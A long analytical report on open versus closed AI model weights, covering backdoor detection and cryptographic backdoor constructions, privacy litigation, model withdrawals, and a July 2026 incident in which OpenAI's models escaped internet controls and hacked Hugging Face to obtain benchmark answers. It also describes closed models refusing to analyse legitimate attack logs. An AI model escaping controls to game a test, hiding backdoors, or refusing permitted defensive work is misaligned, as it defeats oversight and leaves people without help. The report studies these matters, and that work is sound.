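|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's comparison of weights | About 360 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
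| Token search in ToxScreen | 1 billion to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | No comparable count |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The rate matters on a platform with millions of models. If 100 models in a collection of 100,000 have backdoors, a scanner that detects 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about one in 12 flagged models will have a backdoor.

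Backdoors are harder to find when their triggers are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner requires a model to leak its poisoned data. The researchers sampled 512 outputs to see whether this model would do so, and only one was related to the backdoor.

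Model size is another obstacle. TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, spent years studying hidden triggers in AI models. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and degrades badly on large ones. Khilar cites a similar finding for one type of detector. On a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

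BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, won TrojAI's language-model rounds by using models' output probabilities rather than their weights. It looks for the sentence that a backdoor makes the model produce. Once such a sentence has begun, a poisoned model assigns unusually high probability to each following token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. It separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in those rounds. The team also tried it on three closed OpenAI models that it had poisoned through hosted fine-tuning. Having the weights makes such a scan possible without a provider's help, but an API that supplies output probabilities is also enough.

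Attackers can also train models to evade the method. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for showing the sign it relies on. The method then identified none of the triggers, but the backdoors still worked every time.

### The limit that cryptography sets

If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no scanner could quickly find every backdoor in certain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier.

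"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that works with any classifier. The supplier adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature reverses the classifier's decision. A bank that can only query the model has no practical way to find such an input. If the bank has the weights, it may notice the signature check, which this method does not try to hide, but it still cannot produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

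Two other constructions withstand inspection of both the weights and the training data. They apply to networks with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. One of these networks classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)).

Here the *gᵢ* are lists of random numbers, the *bᵢ* are random shifts, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest supplier picks a secret list *k* and draws the *gᵢ* so that each *gᵢ* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. To tell these *gᵢ* from ordinary random numbers, an inspector would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. The other construction replaces the cosine with a function common in modern networks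 and relies on a different hard problem.

A large language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts nearly all of its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors would survive further training. According to Khilar, later researchers have extended the theory to some deeper networks. The proofs still do not show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a model like Kimi K3.

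The theory is more encouraging for defenders facing many kinds of attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can train a recogniser in the same way. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

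An inspector who has just downloaded a model has no labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof does not provide them. The proof also does not cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights. Public inspection is therefore more promising against outsiders who poison training data than against a dishonest developer skilled in cryptography.

### How a fix reaches existing copies

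A researcher who finds a trigger phrase in a popular open-weight model can tell the developer privately, but the developer has no complete list of the people who hold copies. A public warning reaches more of them but also gives attackers the phrase. Users can protect themselves for now by blocking the phrase before it reaches the model. They also have to block variants, since fragments of a trigger often work.

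A lasting repair requires changing the model, and knowing where a flaw shows up inside it is not enough to do that. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Certain internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the switch. In Khilar's experiment, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the scan had examined was restored to its original value.

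Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from models with a backdoor that disabled refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. More specialised retraining has weakened some backdoors even when the defender did not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

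Open and closed developers both face these difficulties, but only a closed provider can move every customer to the repaired version at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it. Repairing the original does not repair its derivatives. Someone who fine-tuned the old version for legal work has to fine-tune and test the new one. Whoever compressed the legal model then has to compress its replacement, and users have to download that. If half of the people who maintain derivatives update them, and half of their users install the update, three-quarters of the users keep the flaw.

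The weakness is greatest for small models on private machines. Inference providers that host very large open models can replace a model for all their customers, as a closed developer can. Perplexity corrected its compressed R1 1776 for its API customers this way, but people who had compressed their own copies had to find and fix the problem themselves.

Central control speeds up a repair only if the provider agrees that one is necessary. If the provider disputes the flaw, outsiders cannot retrain a closed model themselves. If the provider does retrain it, they cannot examine the new weights to see whether the flaw is gone or merely harder to trigger. With an open model, outsiders can do both and share the result.

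The many-eyes argument therefore holds better for finding flaws in weights than for fixing them, so it matters when the weights are inspected. Vetted inspectors who receive the weights before release, as Z.ai's security partners did with GLM-5.3, can report a flaw while the developer still controls every copy. But there are few of them, and they can use only the methods available at the time. Microsoft published its scanner in February 2026, and anyone can run it on open models released years earlier. Closed models of the same age can be scanned only by their providers or by people the providers allow.

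## Surveys and court cases on privacy and control of data

Open weights keep a user's data private only if the user controls the machine that runs the model. Developers often choose open models for privacy, and two recent court cases show how little control people have over chats that a company stores for them. But much of the traffic to open models goes through outside hosts, and business customers can get similar protection from closed providers by contract.

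### What happens to a prompt

When someone sends a question to a hosted chatbot, the app encrypts it in transit and the provider's computers decrypt it so the model can process it. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the question, but the provider can still read it and usually logs both the question and the answer.

How long OpenAI keeps logs depends on the type of customer. According to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, and removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, in both cases unless it is legally obliged to keep the data. It keeps no logs for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while consumers have to change a setting to keep their chats out of training.

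| Where the model runs | Outside company that receives the prompt | Who decides what to log |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer's service | The developer or its cloud partner | The provider, within its contract |
| Open model at an inference provider | The inference provider | The inference provider, within its contract |
| Open model on the organisation's own servers | None | The organisation |
| Open model on the user's own device | None | The user |

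An organisation that rents its servers falls between the second and third rows, because the cloud company controls the hardware.

Customers who use an inference provider can still choose who receives their data and in which country. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. A local company can host an open model in one of these countries if the licence allows, but a closed model is available only if its developer agrees to operate there.

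### What local running does not protect against

Keeping prompts on a laptop protects them only if the laptop is secure. Malware can read them, and so can a thief if the disk is unencrypted. A small clinic that forgets to update its server may expose more patient data than it would by using a provider with a full-time security team. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, notes that an organisation running a model internally becomes responsible for cybersecurity, software updates and legal compliance.

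Tools connected to a local model can also send data out. If a lawyer asks the model to look up a client and it searches the web, the search company receives the client's name. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI agents to other programs. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, writes that security researchers reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in the protocol within eight weeks of its move to the Linux Foundation. No common standard exists for limiting what an agent may do unattended.

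Whoever runs the model may keep logs too. An employee who uses a model on the company's server has privacy from OpenAI but not from the employer, and a court can order the employer to hand over its records.

### What developers want and what they do

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Of those using open models, 51% had deployed them in a working product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplying these figures gives about 40% of all the developers with a deployed open model and 45% with a deployed closed one, a smaller gap than the one between the deployment rates.

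Shrivastava reports that 28% of the developers who chose open models gave privacy as the main reason and 30% gave lower cost. The developers rarely complained about the models' performance. They had more trouble with deployment, scaling and maintenance, much of which a hosted service would handle.

Among professional developers using closed models, the share with one in production rose from 54% at firms with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at firms with more than 1,000. For open models, it rose only from 53% to 57%. Large firms have the most money for servers and plenty of confidential data, so the rate for open models should have risen more if keeping data in-house were their priority. They may get enough privacy from contracts with closed providers, although unfamiliar software and slow internal approval could also explain the pattern.

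Mozilla promotes open-source AI and signed the July letter, so it has an interest in high adoption figures. The gap in production is more credible because Mozilla, as the sponsor, would not have wanted that result.

An earlier survey also had sponsors who favour openness. In 2025 McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. According to McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, 63% said their organisations used an open-source AI model. Their main reasons for satisfaction were performance and ease of use. However, 62% cited cybersecurity as a risk and 54% cited regulatory compliance, so many of them did not see open tools as automatically more secure.

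Lee and colleagues studied comments from heavily discussed posts on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, whose members run models themselves. The posts dated from March 2023 to January 2025, and a single researcher coded the comments. One member said that using a model in therapy required running it locally to protect patients' privacy. Another did not want to send code or personal data to a company "getting rich off my data". Even these enthusiasts weighed privacy against cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API, but another calculated that an Apple computer would need six years of constant use to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices.

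Usage records suggest a gap between the privacy people want and how they use open models. All open-model traffic on OpenRouter goes to outside hosts, so none of it has the privacy of running a model locally. However, such records do not include local use.

### ChatGPT logs as evidence

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for them to be deleted or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*; Wang, 2025).

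The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they are using the model to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required it to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. An American who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 therefore can't assume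 it is gone, although OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access the saved logs.

A separate dispute concerned older chats that users had not deleted. The publishers asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI instead offered only the chats in that sample that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million on 7 November, and Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. He found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on the evidence gave users enough protection, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

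The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. The publishers therefore did not get the deleted chats covered by the first order from this sample. The firm also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how thoroughly it removed personal details. Software can delete a name and still leave an account of an unusual illness or dismissal that a colleague would recognise.

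The demands later grew. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

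Most of the people who wrote these chats had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Their conversations became evidence because the company holding them was a defendant. Someone who runs a model locally avoids this risk, though they could still have to disclose records in a lawsuit of their own. Closed weights did not cause the exposure, however, since an inference provider that logged its customers' use of Llama or Qwen could receive the same kind of order.

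### Character.AI's sale of chats

Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It planned to sell its platform along with the chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that children had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale also included users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given some users. The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it.

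The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, pointing out that Character.AI's privacy policy had told users the company did not sell personal information for money. They also complained that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They wanted the court at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

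The terms announced after the auction partly address the states' objections. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million. Adults' chats will move to the new owner with the platform, but the accounts of users under 18 will not. Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running. The states had also objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors, and the exclusion does not clearly cover chats that someone wrote at 16 if they are now an adult. The court still has to approve the deal and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

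A model keeps what it learned from users' chats even if the chats are left out of the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that Character.AI trains its models on users' interactions and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. The states therefore asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International and its children's programme, Kurbo.

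Open weights would make privacy worse in this case, because a regulator can make one company destroy a closed model but cannot retrieve published weights from everyone who has downloaded them. A clinic that fine-tunes an open model on patient records and then publishes the new weights exposes its patients' data to the same risk.

### Private ways to use closed models

The New York Times case tested zero-retention contracts, and they protected customers' data because OpenAI had no logs from those customers to preserve. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers either, but OpenAI did store their chats, so their protection depended on the court excluding them.

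Such contracts may become harder to get for the most capable models. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they want to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because some attacks are visible only across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system meant to avoid this trade-off, which some customers were testing in August 2026. The system checks related conversations for misuse and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI designed the system for eligible business and API customers, not consumer ChatGPT users.

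Another option is private cloud hosting, where a cloud company runs the closed model in an area reserved for the customer, often under the same terms that cover the customer's email and files. The prompts still reach an outside company, but one the customer already trusts with similar data.

Hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing, aims to hide data even from the company that runs the machine:

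1. The processor runs the model in a protected area of memory, which it encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it.
2. The processor produces a signed statement that identifies the software in that area.
3. The customer's device checks the statement, then sends the prompt in a form that only the protected area can decrypt.

The customer still has to trust the chip maker and hope nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. The statement identifies the program but doesn't prove it is harmless, so someone has to inspect the code for hidden logging. An inference provider could use the same method for open models, which would help customers who want a model as large as Kimi K3 but cannot afford to run it themselves.

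### Who still gains from open weights

Open weights add little privacy for a large company that already keeps its documents in the cloud and can negotiate a zero-retention contract. They help more when an organisation must work offline or when its rules forbid any disclosure to outsiders. They also help when a provider's terms or monitoring would interfere with legitimate work. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model so that data about an attack stayed on its own servers.

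Individuals may gain the most, because they can rarely negotiate a contract with a provider. A therapist in private practice or a journalist with a confidential source can run a small model on an offline laptop. They then don't have to rely on a provider, or its next owner, to keep a promise to delete their data. But they have to secure the laptop themselves and accept a weaker model than the best hosted ones.

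## Cases of models withdrawn or changed by their providers

If someone keeps a private copy of a model, the developer cannot retire or alter that copy, raise its price or cut off its owner. Customers of hosted models have no such protection. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each withdrew a leading model without notice, though most of those customers could switch to another model from the same company. A private copy is most useful to people who cannot tolerate any change in the model, or who might lose all their suppliers at once.

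### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls three days later to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Companies that resold Fable 5 had to withdraw it too. GitHub (2026) announced the same day that it had suspended the model in Copilot, its coding assistant.

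The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that an export order could not have taken away from people who had already downloaded it.

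Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to screen requests and block the Amazon technique. The classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to the older Opus 4.8. Subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and were to pay separately for it after 7 July. Anthropic later moved that date to 12 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

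The suspensions did little practical damage. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and that all the other Claude models stayed online. Suddenly losing a model that businesses had used for two years would have been far more disruptive.

Europeans worried more about the precedent. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the "kill switch" that people had long feared, and adds that running American services in France would not prevent another. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers the fears overblown. He argues that officials reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool they had, and that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure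 its allies. But he also reports that the EU asked for guarantees of access to American chips and models and received none, even informally. The government's motive affects how likely it is to issue another such order, but customers who lose a model need a replacement whatever the motive.

If Fable's weights had been public, its users could have carried on working. They could also have ignored the new classifier, so the order would have achieved very little. Public weights can't protect customers in this way without also taking control away from governments.

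### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from the app the same day. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows language models closely, called the removal "a big surprise". Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

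In September, OpenAI also confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, including the restored GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage is of all users, including those who had no access to GPT-4o. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people.

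Business customers could use GPT-4o inside their own custom assistants until 3 April. OpenAI kept a fixed version from November 2024 in the API, but on 17 February it removed the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Most of this timeline comes from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

Two studies examined the protests. One, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called the unannounced loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such losses were.

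Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them. Users wanted access restored or maintained in 42% of the 27,560 posts that contained a specific demand. They asked for long-term preservation or independent use in only 3.5%. That category includes open weights but also fixed versions kept by OpenAI. Wu has not yet tested how accurately the AI model sorted these demands. A petition for OpenAI to publish the weights had 1,234 signatures the day after GPT-4o's retirement (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). Other users tried to build imitations of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

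Even the people most upset about losing a model mostly wanted OpenAI to keep the service going, and few asked for the model's weights. Many may not have known that the weights could be released, and few would have owned a machine able to run them.

People who keep a copy of a model also keep its faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. If that version's weights had been released openly, anyone who had downloaded them would still have the faulty model.

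### Routine retirements and people cut off by sanctions

Most withdrawals attract no protest. GitHub regularly drops models from Copilot and suggests replacements. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave users 11 days' notice. In July GitHub gave 32 days' notice for six models, and in September it gave 29 days' notice for four more, including Kimi K2.7 Code, which has open weights.

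| Withdrawal | Date | Notice | Who lost access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None | Most ChatGPT users | Use GPT-5; paying users got GPT-4o back within days |
| GPT-4o, retirement | 13 February 2026 | 15 days | Remaining ChatGPT users | Use GPT-5.2, or an older GPT-4o through the API |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | None | All customers | Use older Claude models until July |
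| Opus 4.6 (fast) in Copilot | 29 June 2026 | 11 days | Copilot users | Use Opus 4.8 (fast) |
| Six models in Copilot | 1 September 2026 | 32 days | Copilot users | Use newer models; individuals on annual plans kept Sonnet 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code and three closed models in Copilot | 2 October 2026 | 29 days | Copilot users | Use newer models; run Kimi K2.7 elsewhere |

The last row shows that open weights don't guarantee a hosted service. Sarkar ran into the same problem in a study of reproducibility. But a Kimi user can look for another host with the same weights, or rent a server to run them, and keep using prompts that already work. A user of Opus 4.6 has to find a seller that Anthropic still supplies, and no seller will have the model once Anthropic retires it.

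Sanctions can cut off a country or a single person from digital services. The French AI and Digital Council cites Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in October 2019, after an American executive order. It also cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. A hosted AI model would be subject to the same law, though neither case involved one. A person under sanctions could still run a model already stored on a laptop.

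Open weights help less when a government restricts the customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic had refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contractor under such a ban could not safely use the company's model even if it held the weights. The Pentagon, however, could have removed the guardrails from an open model without asking anyone.

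### What providers promise

Providers more readily promise customers time to switch models than permanent access. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the company will give advance notice before it retires models from the API. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says enterprise and education customers can switch on some older models for "a limited transition period". Larger customers therefore keep access longer than individuals, as they did with GPT-4o.

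In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring back a retired model, but it gives customers no right to use one.

### What makes switching costly

A company that changes models has to redo much of the work it did for the old one:

- It rewrites its prompts, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.
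- It repeats its tests and corrects any program that expected answers in the old format.
- It reconnects the model to its tools and checks that the model still uses them properly.
- If it had fine-tuned the old model, it tunes the new one from the original training data. A LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, and a customer who tuned a hosted model never held the result.

Companies also depend on models their software suppliers chose. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to find out which models these are and whether the suppliers have tested a replacement.

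Published measurements cover only some of the ways a model change burdens users. Claude Marketplaces reports that Anthropic's newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens. At an unchanged price per token, a customer who paid $1,000 to have a set of documents read would pay about $1,300 after upgrading, even with the same supplier. Wu's data give a rough idea of the personal effects. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else was an adequate substitute. Lai describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and had built their working routines around its output.

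Because the cost of switching models varies so much, the useful figure is how often a company has to switch. Suppose each switch takes $15,000 of an engineer's time. A company that has to switch every ten months spends $18,000 a year, while one that keeps the same open model for three years spends $5,000. The second company saves money only if running the model itself costs less than the $13,000 a year it saves on switching, or if a host keeps offering the model for three years. It also misses three years of improvements.

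Open weights thus let a company postpone a switch, but they do not make it easier. Moving from Llama to Qwen takes the same rewriting and testing as moving from GPT to Claude. Splunk's *Beyond Open Weights*, a reply to the July letter, argues that access to weights is only the start, and that companies also need to keep their data, workflows and controls when they change models. Splunk sells software for managing such data, but the point holds for any company that has put most of its work into what it built around the model.

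### The upkeep of a frozen model

A model that never changes becomes less useful as the world changes. It lacks information about laws, products and programming tools that appeared after its training, though a retrieval system can supply some of this. The owner of a private copy also has to find or build a defence against each new kind of attack, whereas Fable's users got the new classifier automatically.

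Someone who has downloaded a model also needs hardware and people who can maintain it. The developer can't raise the price of a model they already have, but if they rent chips to run it, the rental company can charge more. The program that runs the model also needs updates, and a future version may drop support for older model designs.

A model's licence is worth checking before anyone relies on the model for years. Some licences restrict commercial use or end if the user breaks their terms, and a company that grows may no longer qualify for free use.

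A provider that releases one model's weights may not release the next model's. Alibaba released the weights of its earlier flagship but kept Qwen4-Max closed. The French AI and Digital Council similarly thinks it would be risky for Europe to give up training its own models on the grounds that foreign ones are easy to obtain.

### Other ways to secure continuity

The most obvious alternative is to use several closed suppliers, so that if one withdraws a model, the customer can send the work to another. The second model has to be ready, however, and Forrester warns that using several models takes engineering work because they behave differently. Gartner advises companies to decide in advance which tasks can move to another model and which should stop or go back to people.

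A long support contract could require a provider to keep one version available for, say, three years. GitHub's treatment of annual subscribers is a modest example. But a contract cannot override a government order, and many contracts excuse a supplier that cannot deliver because of outside events. Gartner recommends checking those clauses, since the people who wrote most business agreements did not foresee that a government might suspend a model.

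Under an escrow agreement, the developer deposits the weights with a third party, which releases them to customers if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy or the model's retirement. Customers of specialised software have long used similar agreements for source code. The developer of a frontier model would have to trust the third party with its most valuable asset, and customers would need enough hardware to run the model. An export order could also forbid releasing the weights to foreigners.

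| Arrangement | If the developer retires the model | If one supplier is cut off | If a government stops all suppliers in its country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy of an open model | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running, unless the law also forbids its use |
| Open model from several hosts | Available while any host offers it | Move to another host | Move to a host abroad |
| Several closed suppliers | Switch models | Switch models | Works only with a supplier abroad |
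| Long support contract | Available until the contract ends | No protection | No protection |
| Escrow | Available if the agreement covers retirement | Available if the agreement covers it | The third party may be unable to release the weights |

How much a customer should spend on any of these depends on how much an interruption would cost. If a company loses $5,000 for each day without its model and has a 5% chance each year of a 19-day withdrawal like Fable's, its expected loss is 0.05 × 19 × $5,000 = $4,750 a year. That would justify paying $3,000 a year to keep a second closed supplier ready, but not $50,000 a year for a private server. With the same risk, a company that loses $200,000 a day has an expected loss of $190,000 a year and could justify the server.

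The server is less useful if the company already has a second supplier, because then it helps only when both suppliers fail together. If each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are unrelated, both fail together in at most one year in 400. But if a single government decision could stop both, the risk might be close to the one in 20 for a single supplier. Customers outside the United States can't easily dismiss that possibility after summer 2026, when the US government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release, within weeks of its order against Anthropic.

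These customers could add a closed supplier from another country, such as Mistral in France, or keep an open model in reserve. The reserve model only has to handle the tasks that cannot wait, so it can be less capable than the best models. A hospital might use the best closed model every day and keep a small open one on its own server for summarising urgent notes, provided that someone tests it regularly.

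## Incidents in which defenders needed open models

In July 2026, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during a security incident because closed models refused to analyse the evidence. The case shows that a provider's safeguards can block urgent, legitimate work, but not that open release helps defenders on balance, because attackers can download the same models and vetted access to a closed model might have solved Hugging Face's problem.

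### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruders were OpenAI's models. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can write working attacks on known software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its systems to get them. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

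The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published later.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's models reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 | The models break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
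| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity on its internal network |
| 20 | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried to work out what the intruder had done by sending the attacker's logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Fable's new classifier may have made a refusal more likely.

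Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped the company reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions over five days. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the logs nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

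Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with both detecting and analyzing the attack, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis and does not name the model that detected the attack.

### How far one incident supports the argument

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's head of AI policy, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that they let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

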